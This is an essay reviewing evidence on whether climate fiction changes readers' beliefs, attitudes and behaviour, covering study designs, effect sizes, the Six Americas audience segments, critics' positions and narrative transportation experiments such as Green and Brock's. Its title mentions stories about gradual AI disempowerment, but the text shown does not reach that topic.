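# Does climate fiction change what readers believe? The evidence, and what it predicts for stories about gradual AI disempowerment

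## What climate fiction is and how its influence can be measured

Climate fiction, or cli-fi, is fiction in any genre that is explicitly about human-caused climate change. The blogger Dan Bloom is usually credited with coining the short name in 2011, but earlier examples include Bruce Sterling's *Heavy Weather* (1994) and Maggie Gee's *The Ice People* (1998). Some critics classify all climate fiction as science fiction. *The Influence of Climate Fiction* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2018) treats it as a category that cuts across genres, and the nineteen works selected for the study include thrillers, satire, noir, young adult novels and realist literary fiction. All nineteen present climate change as a grave threat to people and other species, unlike Michael Crichton's *State of Fear*, an anti-environmentalist thriller on the same subject. Some critics also count Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*, but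 it does not meet the definition used here because McCarthy never explains what destroyed its world.

Two novels show the range of climate fiction. Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior* (2012) is set in present-day Tennessee, so readers don't have to imagine a different world. Its heroine, Dellarobia, finds a vast swarm of monarch butterflies and goes to work for a visiting scientist who is studying them. She learns from him about climate change and extinction, and at the end she leaves a bad marriage and goes to college. Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Windup Girl* (2009) is set in the twenty-third century, in a slowly flooding Bangkok that is one of the few megacities left. One of its main characters is an enslaved artificial human who wins her freedom through violence. By August 2017, each book had more than 50,000 ratings on the book-review site Goodreads.

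A reader of Kingsolver might form a new belief about what is happening to insects now, while a reader of Bacigalupi might find it easier to picture a ruined future. A questionnaire that detects the first change could easily miss the second.

For a long time hardly anyone tried to measure how climate fiction affects readers. In 2013 the climatologist Judith Curry spoke of fiction as a way to smuggle serious topics into readers' minds, and in 2015 a magazine ran a headline asking whether books could save the planet. Scholars in ecocriticism, the branch of literary study that deals with culture and the environment, had a similar hope, though they often left it unstated. Yet when Schneider-Mayerson looked for evidence, he found dozens of studies on environmental films and only one on environmental fiction, which was about animal welfare. He surveyed American readers of climate fiction himself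 and named the approach empirical ecocriticism, which uses surveys, interviews and experiments to study how real audiences respond to environmental stories.

Schneider-Mayerson, Weik von Mossner and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Ecocriticism*, attribute the gap to the habits of two academic fields. Ecocritics have many ideas about how voice, genre or point of view might affect readers, but rarely test them. Environmental social scientists test their claims, but mostly on journalism and campaign messages, and they tend to ignore how a story is told. The editors want to combine the two approaches, though they don't claim that an experiment can settle what a novel means or whether it is any good.

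### Belief, attitude, intention and behaviour

The claim that a novel "changes people" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A belief is something a person takes to be true, for example that climate change will cause more droughts. An attitude is how the person feels about an issue or ranks it against others, such as how worried she is about climate change or whether she puts it above taxes when she votes. An intention is a plan, such as to write to her representative. Behaviour is what she does, such as posting the letter or donating money.

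Belief, worry and behaviour can differ widely, as current American opinion shows. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,068 American adults from April 2026. In it, 68% thought global warming was happening and 66% were at least somewhat worried about it, but only 29% were very worried. Only 31% said they discussed it with family and friends at least occasionally, and 29% said they had bought something in the past year to reward a company for acting on it.

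People can also hold one belief about global warming without holding another. In the same survey, 68% expected it to do at least moderate harm to plants and animals, while 45% expected that much harm to themselves. A reader of *Flight Behavior* could become quite certain that warming harms butterflies without becoming more worried that it will harm her.

Researchers can measure the first three outcomes with a questionnaire at almost no cost, but behaviour is harder to measure. The cheap method is to ask people what they have done, as the American survey did, but their answers depend on memory and on the wish to look good. A better method is to give people a real choice, such as whether to donate part of their participation fee, and record what they choose, although this covers only one small act on one day.

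### What each kind of study can establish

The simplest design is a survey of people who have already read a climate novel. Its strengths are hard to reproduce in a laboratory: the readers chose the book, finished it in their own time and can describe in their own words what stayed with them. But the researcher has to rely on readers' own accounts of how the book influenced them. As Schneider-Mayerson says of his own survey, readers can be mistaken about their experiences, and a book may affect them in ways they never notice.

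Comparing readers with non-readers avoids asking people to judge their own case, but it is open to self-selection. People choose what they read, so the two groups may have differed before anyone opened the book. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, half of them worried about the climate, and a novel has no effect on anyone who reads it. If 100 of the worried adults and 25 of the others read it, 80% of readers will be worried, compared with 46% of non-readers. That gap of 34 percentage points comes entirely from who chose to read the novel.

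Real climate novels probably attract readers who already care about climate change, because most have their subject on the back cover. Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing readers with non-readers of the same age, education and politics, but this doesn't account for differences they didn't think to measure, such as having a friend who is an activist or a well that ran dry last summer.

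A before-and-after study asks the same people the same questions before and after they read. This accounts for differences in where people started, but doesn't show why their answers changed. A heatwave may have been in the news between the two surveys, or people may have guessed what the researcher hoped to find and answered accordingly. If readers chose the book themselves, self-selection is also still a problem, though a less obvious one. Someone may buy a climate novel because her worry is already rising, and it might have kept rising without the novel.

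In a randomised experiment, researchers recruit people and randomly assign them to read either a climate story or a control story, an unrelated piece of fiction of roughly the same length. Afterwards everyone answers the same questions. Because the assignment has no connection with anybody's politics, past or friends, the two groups will be alike on average in every respect, including the ones nobody thought to measure. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow, and statisticians can calculate how large they are likely to be. In every other design, the reader's own reasons for choosing the book, or for choosing it at that moment, stay mixed up with its effect.

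The control story rules out the reading and the attention as causes of any later difference between the groups, since both have spent twenty minutes reading fiction for a researcher. That leaves the content of the climate story. To find out whether it mattered that the content came as fiction, a researcher needs another group that reads the same information as plain fact.

Few volunteers will read a 400-page novel on request, so randomised experiments mostly use short stories. Experimenters also give these stories to people who would never have picked them up. The results therefore estimate a story's effect on the sort of people who took part, which may be larger or smaller than its effect on those who would seek it out. The experiments don't measure how many people would seek it out, and a novelist's influence depends on that too.

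These measurements are taken within minutes of reading. To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers ask both groups the same questions again days or weeks later, and any remaining difference between the groups is the delayed effect. They need both groups because opinions also drift for reasons unrelated to the story. They also need most people to come back. If the readers who were annoyed by the climate story drop out, those who remain will look more persuaded than the original group was, which reintroduces the self-selection that the experiment was designed to exclude. The first experiment on climate fiction, published in 2020, included a follow-up after one month.

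### How big is a small effect?

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit, usually *d*. To calculate it, they subtract the control group's average from the story group's average and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Suppose people rate their worry about climate change from 1 to 7, and the standard deviation of their ratings is 1.5. A *d* of 0.2 is then a shift of 0.3 points (0.2 × 1.5). If the control group averages 4.5, the story group averages 4.8.

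The two groups would still look nearly identical. If answers follow a bell curve, the two groups' curves overlap by about 92%. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who read the climate story would be more worried about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. Even at a *d* of 0.5, a shift of 0.75 points, the curves overlap by about 80%.

A small shift in the average can still matter a good deal at the far end of the scale. Suppose that only people whose worry is above 6 ever write to a politician. On the same bell curve, about 16% of the control group and about 21% of the story group are above 6. Whether this difference matters depends on whether those people really do act and whether the shift lasts, and an experiment that ends with the worry question tests neither condition.

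An average also doesn't show how individual readers moved. On a scale of whole numbers, an average rise of 0.3 could mean that three readers in ten went up a point and the others stayed put. It could also mean that four in ten went up a point and one in ten, irritated by the story, went down a point. A campaigner would want to know which it was.

Small effects are also hard to detect. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large in fewer than one study in twenty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2 by that standard, they need about 390 people in each group, and for a *d* of 0.1 they need close to 1,600. So when a follow-up with a few hundred readers finds no significant difference, the effect may have vanished, or it may have halved and become too small for the study to detect reliably.

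### The Six Americas

To find out who moved, researchers need some way of sorting people by where they stood at the start. In the United States the standard scheme is the Six Americas, which researchers at Yale and George Mason universities drew from a large national survey in the autumn of 2008. The George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Global Warming's Six Americas* describes the groups as follows:

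- The Alarmed are convinced that global warming is real, human-caused and urgent, and they strongly support climate policies, though most don't know what they or others can do about it.
- The Concerned also think that it is real and serious but tend to see the damage as far off, so it ranks lower among their priorities.
- The Cautious have not made up their minds.
- The Disengaged know little about it and rarely or never hear about it in the media.
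- The Doubtful think that it isn't happening or is part of a natural cycle, and give it little thought.
- The Dismissive reject it outright, and most of them endorse conspiracy theories, for example that it is a hoax.

The original questionnaire was long, but a later version sorts people with four questions: how important global warming is to them personally, how worried they are about it, how much they think it will harm them, and how much they think it will harm future generations. All four measure beliefs and attitudes, so a separate measurement is needed to tell whether someone who moves from Concerned to Alarmed has also changed her behavior.

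Schneider-Mayerson suggests judging a climate novel by moves of this size, from one group to its neighbour, and not by whether it converts the Dismissive. That seems a fair standard, and many people could make such a move. Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal's *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2024* classes 54% of Americans as Alarmed or Concerned and another 18% as Cautious. But the Alarmed alone had grown from 15% to 26% in ten years, so a study that followed readers over that decade without a control group would probably have found them more worried at the end, whatever they had been reading.

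The group readers start in also limits what a study can find. An Alarmed reader who already rates her worry at 7 out of 7 cannot give a higher rating, however strongly a story affects her. If most participants are like her, the average will barely rise, and the researchers may conclude that the story had little effect when their scale could not have shown a larger one.

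## The main views on what climate fiction does to readers

People were arguing about whether climate fiction influences readers well before anyone ran an experiment on it. In July 2014 the *New York Times* asked six contributors whether fiction would affect how people react to climate change, and Physics Today's *New York Times: "Will fiction influence how we react to climate change?"* (2014) summarised their answers. Heidi Cullen, chief scientist at Climate Central, thought fiction could change behaviour. George Marshall, founder of the Climate Outreach and Information Network, thought it would mostly confirm what people already believed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute warned that far-fetched disaster films could mislead audiences and help climate deniers make their case.

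All three positions still have defenders. Several novelists and literary scholars hold a fourth, that nobody should judge a novel by how many people it persuades.

### The case that fiction changes minds

The case for climate fiction starts from the poor record of fact-based messages, which *Empirical Ecocriticism* says have had "stunningly meager results" over decades. Its editors, Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues, give three reasons. Many people think environmental problems have little to do with their daily lives, so they pay no attention. Those who do struggle to grasp processes too large for anyone to see. And sceptics who understand the message search it for weaknesses. The editors think a story can overcome all three obstacles, because a good plot makes a dull subject interesting, people already use stories to make sense of their lives, and an absorbed reader raises fewer objections.

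Manjana Milkoreit, a political scientist who studies imagination in climate politics, focuses on how hard it is to picture the future. In *Climate Change and the Imagination* (2015), an interview with the Potsdam research institute IASS, she points out that people don't know how human life in 2074 would differ between 1.5°C and 3°C of warming. A novel can show a character living in one of those worlds. In *The Socio-Climatic Imaginary*, a later interview with Carbon Copy, she calls this "an extended mental simulation". Readers can decide which parts of that future they like and which they would hate to live through, and then think about which present choices lead there.

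Milkoreit also argues that societies have to imagine and debate possible futures together, and that a popular story gives them something to talk about. Her example is *Game of Thrones*, a television series in which noble families fight for power while a deadly winter approaches. It isn't climate fiction in the strict sense, but activists have treated it as a climate parable. Milkoreit thought the comparison could start "a dinner-table conversation about climate change" and reach far more people than the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. If she is right, a study that questions only readers will miss any effect on the people they talk to.

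Some authors also hope to reach people who may never open a non-fiction book such as Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, according to Harvard Magazine's *How Stories Help Us Cope with Climate Change*. Cullen argued in 2014 that knowledge gained through emotion influences behaviour more than rational knowledge does. She cited *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, which made the inhumanity of slavery vivid to readers before the American Civil War, and *The Jungle*, which did the same for conditions in the meat industry. In *On the Limits of Empirical Ecocriticism*, Lahtinen and Löytty (2024) mention *Black Beauty*, after which British owners gave up a type of bridle that hurt their horses.

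These precedents are weaker evidence than they seem, because people remember the novels that were followed by reform and forget the rest. It is also hard to tell how much difference Harriet Beecher Stowe's book made, because nobody can observe the 1850s without it.

Advocates of climate fiction put their hopes in many stories rather than a single novel with the influence attributed to *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. In *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson calls for "a constant stream of climate narratives" from novelists, filmmakers and musicians, because the effect of a message tends to fade unless it is repeated. He points to advertising, an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year that depends on stories having lasting effects. He and his co-editors likewise hope for "a torrent of texts". They argue that economic and political systems need ordinary people's consent,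 or at least their acquiescence, and that much of what ordinary people think about the environment comes through media.

The amount of media people consume is both a reason for hope and a problem. The editors cite estimates that the average American in 2020 spent 5.7 hours a day with traditional media and 7.5 hours with digital media. Reading a ten-hour novel therefore takes less time than one day's media use. The argument from accumulation is about a whole culture, so an experiment with one short story can test only a small part of that argument.

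In *Imaginary Politics*, Milkoreit (2017) conceded that neither theory nor data yet supported recent claims that science fiction could help transform society, and she set out to supply some of the theory. In the later interview, she still said there was "no good research" on exactly how fiction improves people's ability to imagine the future.

### The case that it changes little

Marshall predicted that climate fiction "will reinforce existing views rather than shift them". He wrote that readers unconvinced about climate change would take the stories as "proof that this issue is a fiction, exaggerated for dramatic effect", while those already convinced would enjoy them, though an overblown apocalypse might put off even them. On his account, a story can affect every reader and still leave the public as divided as before.

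Schneider-Mayerson grants that most sceptics will never read a climate novel, and he suggests that authors who want to reach them should stop marketing their work as climate fiction. That might attract more readers, but it doesn't answer Marshall's other point, because a sceptic who comes across climate change in a thriller can still dismiss it as something the author made up.

This dispute is partly about what counts as success. A novel that moves a reader from Concerned to Alarmed would reinforce a view she already held, as Marshall predicts, but it would also meet Schneider-Mayerson's standard.

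Emma Pattee, a climate journalist and novelist, doubts that climate fiction is what makes readers care about the climate. In an essay for Literary Hub, she argues that the boom in the genre is "happening because we already care". She came to the subject as an optimist. She once stood in her kitchen for two hours reading Jenny Offill's novel *Weather*, ended up in tears, and then took a call about her taxes. She also describes people who love talking about Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* but shy away when she brings up her family's struggle over whether to give up flying. She thinks many readers grew up using books as an escape, and that a book that makes them weep may be a poor way to get them to protest.

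We can't tell from the history of the boom whether she is right. *Harvard Magazine* describes a substantial increase in climate-related submissions and acquisitions in publishing since the mid-2010s, and the Alarmed share of Americans rose over much the same period. The books may have made readers more worried, but self-selection is again a problem, this time on the scale of a country, because people who were already worried may have created the market for the books. The literary scholar Adeline Johns-Putra told *Smithsonian Magazine* that both happen, in "a feedback loop" where books raise awareness and awareness raises demand for books. The two trends are consistent with all three explanations.

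Even if Pattee is right about where the boom came from, a novel commissioned because the public is worried may still worry a reader who wasn't.

National opinion figures don't show whether climate fiction changes readers' beliefs either. Not long after a run of climate-themed films in 2018, the critic Amy Brady noted that only 29% of Americans were very worried about the climate and argued that fiction writers could help change that. Leiserowitz and colleagues found the same share in April 2026. This seems to count against Brady's view, but nobody knows what the share would have been without the books and films.

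### The case that it can do harm

Cameron Brick, a University of Amsterdam researcher who studies climate engagement, told Pattee that frightening fiction can make people "feel a lot of anxiety and want to disconnect". He limited this concern to stories that create grief and terror without showing that anyone can prevent the disaster, what people are already doing about it, or who is helping. Brick also rejects the assumption, common among campaigners, that action will necessarily follow once enough people are concerned.

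Readers can also act on a story in ways its author would hate. Karen Russell's short story "The Ghost Birds" follows a birdwatcher looking for the ghosts of birds in a future where all birds are extinct. Russell told Pattee about a commenter who said the story made him want to save as much money as he could, so his children could buy water and air, rather than save the birds or the planet. He is only one commenter, but his response shows what a questionnaire can miss. He appears to have taken the story's warning very seriously, and a researcher who asked him only how worried he was about the future would probably have counted the story as a success.

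Other readers draw hostile conclusions. Schneider-Mayerson found that Bacigalupi's *The Water Knife*, a thriller about drought in the American Southwest, left some readers afraid of climate migrants. He reasons that if literature is powerful enough to do good, it can also do damage. He and Brick both think stories can influence people and worry about the direction of that influence, so on this point they are closer to each other than either is to Marshall.

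A subtler worry is that disaster stories make disaster seem bound to happen. Russell, who writes dystopian fiction herself, fears that writers have imagined the worst future so often "that it's come to feel inevitable". She finds it easier to invent domed cities for the rich than a world where people live well. Milkoreit said similarly in 2015 that a story can draw attention to one possible future and leave all the others unnoticed, so she wanted a greater variety of stories. Lahtinen and Löytty add that repetition can make risks feel overwhelming, or even comical once the images become clichés. These arguments count against any simple version of the constant stream idea, because another twenty novels about drowned cities might do less good than the first few, or might do harm.

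### Whether anyone should test a novel for influence

Omar El Akkad, the author of *American War*, told Pattee that the idea of art as "a problem to be solved" is "particularly insidious". He called the search for the perfect climate novel, one that would change people's minds and fix the crisis, "nonsensical". Russell objected on grounds of craft, saying that if she used a story to broadcast her politics, it might end up "sounding like a very bad Op-Ed".

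Pattee illustrates the difference with Anthony Doerr's *Cloud Cuckoo Land*. Its fifteenth-century characters live among dozens of kinds of animals, while a girl in the twenty-second century meets only virtual ones, apart from an ant. A World Wildlife Fund billboard makes a similar point with the slogan "Love it or lose it." A survey asking whether people should protect nature might give the novel and the billboard the same score, although reading the novel is nothing like glancing at a billboard. Offill dealt with the tension by putting information about activist organisations on a website that accompanies *Weather*, for readers who finish the novel and want to do something.

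Some scholars share the novelists' unease. The ecocritic Nicole Seymour objects to the "instrumentalist" habit of valuing environmental art for its power to teach correct feelings or produce activism. She thinks this habit makes environmentalism look preachy and distracts critors from other things art can do, such as bearing witness to a crisis or giving people an outlet for their feelings. She admits that her own work is somewhat instrumentalist, since she wants critics to recognise a wider range of environmental emotions.

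Greg Garrard, another leading ecocritic, wrote a chapter called "Two Cheers for Empirical Ecocriticism" for the book edited by Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues. He applauds the new field for challenging untested assumptions and for using interpretive methods as well as numbers. One of his reservations is that measurement can make a reader's changing response look fixed. A reader who felt grief, then irritation, then grief again may appear in the results only as a 5 out of 7. Lydia Nixon (2024), in her *Book Review* of the volume, highlights his related concern that people tend to treat data as simply true, so figures about readers could mislead scholars more than the theories they are supposed to correct.

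Lahtinen and Löytty, literary scholars in Finland, worry that experiments leave out the historical circumstances that help give a book its effect. Many Finns credit Yrjö Kokko's 1950 book about the whooper swan with saving the bird from extinction. The book moved people partly because many readers saw in the swan their country's painful recovery from the Second World War. Researchers who gave the book to volunteers today could not recreate those circumstances.

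How a novel is taught also affects what readers take from it. In a Finnish study of about 100 upper secondary students, one class had already read the assigned novel, Emmi Itäranta's *Memory of Water*, a dystopia about drought, in an earlier course. They had discussed its characters and structure then, but had not connected it with the environmental crisis. When the effect depends so much on how people come to a book, it is hard to attribute it to the book itself. Lahtinen and Löytty conclude that results in this field will always be specific to particular cases, and they warn that research aimed at solving environmental problems could reduce literature to "an ideological tool".

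Yet they defend the method, because researchers can learn some things about reading only by asking readers. They think its clearest achievement so far is showing that environmental books and films don't always affect audiences as their authors intended. A critic who analyses a text closely, with an ideal reader in mind, would have trouble discovering that.

Schneider-Mayerson replied to the objectors that countless critics and authors have said climate stories will help to solve climate change. Unlike many arguments about the arts, he told Pattee, "this is an empirical claim". Critics who make that claim can hardly object when someone tests it. Ecocritics have made such claims from early on. In 1998 Richard Kerridge and Neil Sammells wrote of evaluating texts partly by their "usefulness as responses to environmental crisis", and in 2001 Lawrence Buell hoped that a new kind of literary imagination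 would help "make the world a better place".

*Empirical Ecocriticism* replies to Seymour that the effect of bearing witness on readers and viewers is still worth knowing. It also suggests that "instrumentalism" may not deserve its bad name during an emergency. The second reply is weaker, because the urgency of a problem doesn't make a novel a good tool for solving it.

The empirical reply counts against anyone who promises that fiction will change readers' opinions, but El Akkad makes no such promise. Even if an experiment showed that *American War* changed nobody's opinion, it wouldn't refute his view of what art is for.

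### The facts in dispute

The other three views make predictions that researchers can check:

- **Who reads climate fiction?** If nearly all its readers are already worried, then Marshall is right about its reach, whatever the books might do to other people.
- **By what route does a story persuade?** The editors of *Empirical Ecocriticism* expect absorbed readers to raise fewer objections. Marshall expects doubters to raise an extra one, that the story is invented.
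- **How long does the change last?** For stories to accumulate, some of the effect of one has to survive until the reader meets the next.
- **Does fiction add anything to facts?** A plain article might shift the same readers just as far. The case for novels would then depend on whether they reach people who won't read the article, or whether their effects last longer.
- **Does action follow?** Brick expects fear to drive people away when a story gives them nothing to do. David Hanauer, who studies literature empirically, complains that research on environmental stories has concentrated on awareness, which is a long way from activism.

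## How a story might change a belief

Social psychologists have proposed how a story might change a belief. Suppose someone who has never thought much about insects reads *Flight Behavior*. The plot holds her attention, so she stops noticing the room. She pictures the butterflies on the mountainside and begins to fear for them. Psychologists call this combination of attention, mental imagery and feeling transportation. She may also identify with Dellarobia, which means taking her point of view and wanting what she wants, including an explanation of why the butterflies have come. When the visiting scientist provides one, the reader does less counterarguing, meaning that she silently objects less than she might if a campaigner told her the same thing. She comes to believe that warming harms butterflies, and she still believes it after finishing the book.

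People discard much of what they accept in a story once it ends. Viewers of *Game of Thrones*, for example, accept dragons while watching but don't believe in them afterwards. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, gave three reasons why other beliefs might last beyond the story. Absorbed readers may be less inclined to argue with what they read. The story may feel like something that happened to them, and direct experience can strongly shape attitudes. They may also grow fond of the characters and give more weight to what those characters believe.

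Green and Brock based the first of these reasons on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read by default and have to make an effort to disbelieve it. An absorbed reader doesn't want to stop and make that effort. Stories also give her few prompts to do so, since authors tend to imply their claims and publishers sell stories as entertainment. She will reject obvious inventions such as dragons without prompting, but she could easily pick up the idea that shopping malls are dangerous without noticing that anyone had suggested it.

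### Green and Brock's experiments

The mall example comes from Green and Brock's main story, "Murder at the Mall", nine pages adapted from Sherwin Nuland's bestseller *How We Die*. A college student called Joan goes to a mall with her little sister Katie, and a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. The story suggests that malls are unsafe, that psychiatric patients need closer supervision and that the world is unjust, although Nuland was writing about the physiology of dying and wasn't arguing for any of these claims.

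To measure transportation, Green and Brock asked students at Ohio State University to rate fifteen statements from 1 to 7 after reading, for a total between 15 and 105. Some statements concern attention ("I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative", where agreeing lowers the score), some concern feeling, and four concern how vividly the reader pictured individual characters. To check the scale, they rewrote the story so that Katie giggles while watching a clown blow bubbles, and the average score fell from 74 to 62.

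In three experiments with the murder story, Green and Brock compared the beliefs of the more absorbed half of the students with those of the less absorbed half. In the largest experiment, with 274 students, the more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common, by a *d* of about 0.3. They were also more likely to see the world as unjust and to agree that crime doesn't pay. The difference in beliefs about supervising psychiatric patients was too small to be reliable in that experiment, but when all three were pooled, the more absorbed readers' beliefs were closer to the story on every measure. The more absorbed readers also liked both sisters more.

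Counterarguing was harder to measure. When the researchers asked students to list their thoughts, they got reactions such as "Horrifying", which they couldn't classify as for or against any belief. So in the second experiment, with 69 students, they asked readers to go back through the story and circle any "false notes", places where it contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed half circled about four on average, and the less absorbed half more than ten. This fits the theory, but the readers were looking for faults because they had been asked to, and they may have had few objections while reading. The sample was also too small to test whether finding fewer false notes explained the difference in beliefs.

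Green and Brock also told some students that the story was a newspaper report and others that it was fiction. The label made no difference to how absorbed they were and little consistent difference to what they believed. Many students forgot which label they had seen, so in a fourth experiment the researchers made everyone confirm it before reading. Nearly all then remembered it, and the label still made no difference. This is some evidence against George Marshall's prediction that doubters will dismiss a climate story because someone invented it. But the students had little stake in whether malls are safe, while a person who has spent years arguing that global warming is a hoax has a strong reason to discount a novel because it is fiction.

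### How much stories persuade on average

These experiments used American undergraduates and two short stories. To estimate how much stories persuade people in general, researchers use meta-analysis, which averages the results of many experiments and usually gives more weight to the more precise ones. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) reports separate averages for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) does the same for radio, television and film, using 63 comparisons between people who received a story and people who received nothing or something unrelated.

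Braddock and Dillard report correlations (*r*) between receiving a story and agreeing with it. When the two groups are the same size, *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²). For beliefs, *r* is 0.17, so *d* = 0.34/√(1 − 0.0289) ≈ 0.35.

| Outcome | Braddock and Dillard: *r* (number of studies) | Converted to *d* | Rahmani and colleagues: standardised effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.17 (37) | 0.35 | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.55) |
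| Attitudes | 0.19 (40) | 0.39 | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.40) |
| Intentions | 0.17 (28) | 0.35 | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.48) |
| Behaviour | 0.23 (5) | 0.47 | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.41) |

Nearly all of these effects fall between the conventional benchmarks for small and medium. The effect on behaviour is the largest in the older analysis and the smallest in the newer one, but the older figure is based on only five studies. The newer estimate is uncertain too, because its interval extends almost to zero.

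A climate novel probably has a smaller effect than these averages. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, where conditions were closer to ordinary life, and the interval for the field experiments included zero. Their analysis also excluded printed stories. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found an overall correlation of only 0.063, a *d* of about 0.13. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. Health leaflets with a patient's story differ greatly from a novel like *The Windup Girl*, but the result is a reason not to assume that an average for films applies to books.

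We also can't tell from the averages how the stories worked. An experiment that randomly assigns people to a story can show that the story changed their answers without showing whether transportation contributed to the change.

### From one animal to all of them

The first experiments on environmental fiction were about cruelty to animals. The Polish researchers Małecki, Sorokowski and colleagues gave people extracts from fiction in which someone abuses an animal, then asked about their attitudes to animal welfare. One extract came from Marek Krajewski's novel *Władca liczb* ("The Lord of the Numbers"). *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* (2024), an experimental study from the London School of Economics, reports in its literature review that this research, with 1,833 participants, found an increase in both feelings and attitudes favourable to animal welfare.

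In most of these experiments the story was about a specific animal, while the questions were about animals in general, so readers applied some of their sympathy for that animal to others the story never mentioned. *Flight Behavior* depends on a similar step, since a reader who grieves for one swarm of monarchs has to connect that loss with a warming planet.

The connection between an act and the suffering it causes is harder to show in climate fiction. In a story about animal abuse, the cruelty and the suffering are usually in the same scene, and few readers would doubt that one caused the other. In a climate novel, the people who caused the warming may be long dead, or may include the reader. Opinions about climate change also follow party lines, at least in the United States, in a way that opinions about beating animals do not. The Polish results make it plausible that fiction can change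 environmental attitudes, but we can't infer from them how much it would change attitudes to climate change.

### Distant problems and imaginable futures

Transportation theory applies to any story. Two other ideas from psychology might explain why a novel could help with climate change in particular.

One possible explanation comes from construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. People tend to think abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, or that happen to people unlike themselves, and concretely about things that are close. Someone planning a wedding two years ahead thinks about love and family, but a week before it she thinks about seating. Melissa Merry and Rodger Payne, in *Faculty Research Report on American Public Opinion* (Buckley, Clayton and colleagues, 2023), describe climate change as abstract, hard to understand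 and, for many people, distant in time and place. A novelist can set it in the reader's own country and decade and describe its effects in sensory detail.

If distance is the obstacle, stories set nearby and in the present should work best, at least for people who aren't yet worried. Results from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication are consistent with this. According to its funder, AVDF, the programme tested true radio stories on about 7,000 Americans. Among the people least concerned about the climate, the most effective stories included one about flooding on Tybee Island and one about a Montana fishing guide watching the effects of melting glaciers. Among the Concerned and Alarmed, the most effective were about solutions, such as a St. Louis church that installed solar panels. But the funder gives no effect sizes, and the stories differed in much more than distance.

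The other idea is the simulation heuristic, described by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can imagine it. Green and Brock cite a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter on how imagining a scenario affects people's estimates of its likelihood. Green and Brock's own result on violence fits this idea, since the readers most absorbed in a story about a stabbing thought stabbings were more common. A reader of *The Windup Girl* has spent many hours imagining a flooding Bangkok, so she can picture that future more easily than one she has seen only in a graph, and it may seem more likely to her.

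This would happen even though the novel has given her no new evidence about sea levels. A persuasive author can make an improbable future as easy to picture as a probable one. Readers of Crichton's *State of Fear*, for example, may find it easier to imagine environmentalists faking disasters. If novels help people think through possible futures, as Milkoreit hopes, they may also lead readers to overestimate the chances of the futures that the best novelists describe.

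The two ideas imply different choices for an author. If construal level matters most, Bacigalupi would have done better to set his book in present-day Miami. If the simulation heuristic matters most, the twenty-third-century setting does little harm as long as he describes it in enough detail. An experimenter could compare the two ideas by giving different readers versions of the same plot, some with the date and place changed and others with the setting kept but the detail removed.

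### A sportsman on the radio

In *Personal Stories Can Shift Climate Change Beliefs and Risk Perceptions*, Gustafson, Rosenthal, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2020) played political moderates and conservatives a true radio story in which a North Carolina sportsman describes how climate change has already affected the places he loves. In both of their experiments, the story increased listeners' belief in global warming and their sense of the risk. Gustafson told Grist that he was surprised by how much the conservatives' views had changed.

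The researchers also concluded that the story changed beliefs by stirring emotion, because listeners who felt more worry and compassion held beliefs closer to the story's. This matches the part of transportation theory that concerns feeling. The sportsman tells listeners that what he has seen makes him very sad, and he is the sort of man many of them might know. But the evidence that emotion caused the change is weaker than the evidence that the story changed beliefs, because the researchers could choose who heard the story but not who was moved by it.

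### Does absorption cause the change?

Studies of transportation, or absorption in a story, have the same weakness. If absorption causes persuasion, making a dull climate novel more gripping will also make it more persuasive. But if absorption is mainly a sign that readers already agreed, the improved novel may sell better without having any more effect on each reader.

People's existing views probably affect how absorbed they become. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a later study, 152 students read about a gay man attending a reunion at his college fraternity. Students with relevant experience, such as having gay friends or relatives, were more absorbed in the story, and they probably already had more favourable attitudes to gay men. More absorbed students held beliefs closer to the story's whether or not they had this experience, so the experience can't fully explain the link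 between absorption and belief. But many other things could also make a reader receptive.

A survey about the film *Don't Look Up* shows how hard this is to sort out. In the 2021 satire, two astronomers can't get the American government to deal with an approaching comet. Its director, Adam McKay, intended it as an allegory of climate change, but nobody in it mentions the climate, so it isn't climate fiction as defined here. Merry and Payne's *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up* surveyed 2,045 Americans in April and May 2022, 23% of whom had seen the film. It asked those viewers, many of whom had seen it months earlier, to rate three statements about how absorbed they had been, such as "I was mentally involved in the film while I was watching it".

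Compared with people who hadn't seen the film, highly absorbed viewers were more concerned about climate change, more motivated to act and more supportive of climate policy. Merry and Payne found such associations among Republicans as well as Democrats, and conclude that absorbing entertainment can shape public opinion. But they didn't assign anyone to watch the film and didn't know what viewers had thought about the climate beforehand. Viewers who were already worried would have had good reason to find the astronomers' frustration gripping, while those who thought the worry overblown could easily have found the film smug. In a fuller account, Buckley and colleagues report average absorption scores of 4.08 out of 5 for strong Democrats and 3.60 for strong Republicans.

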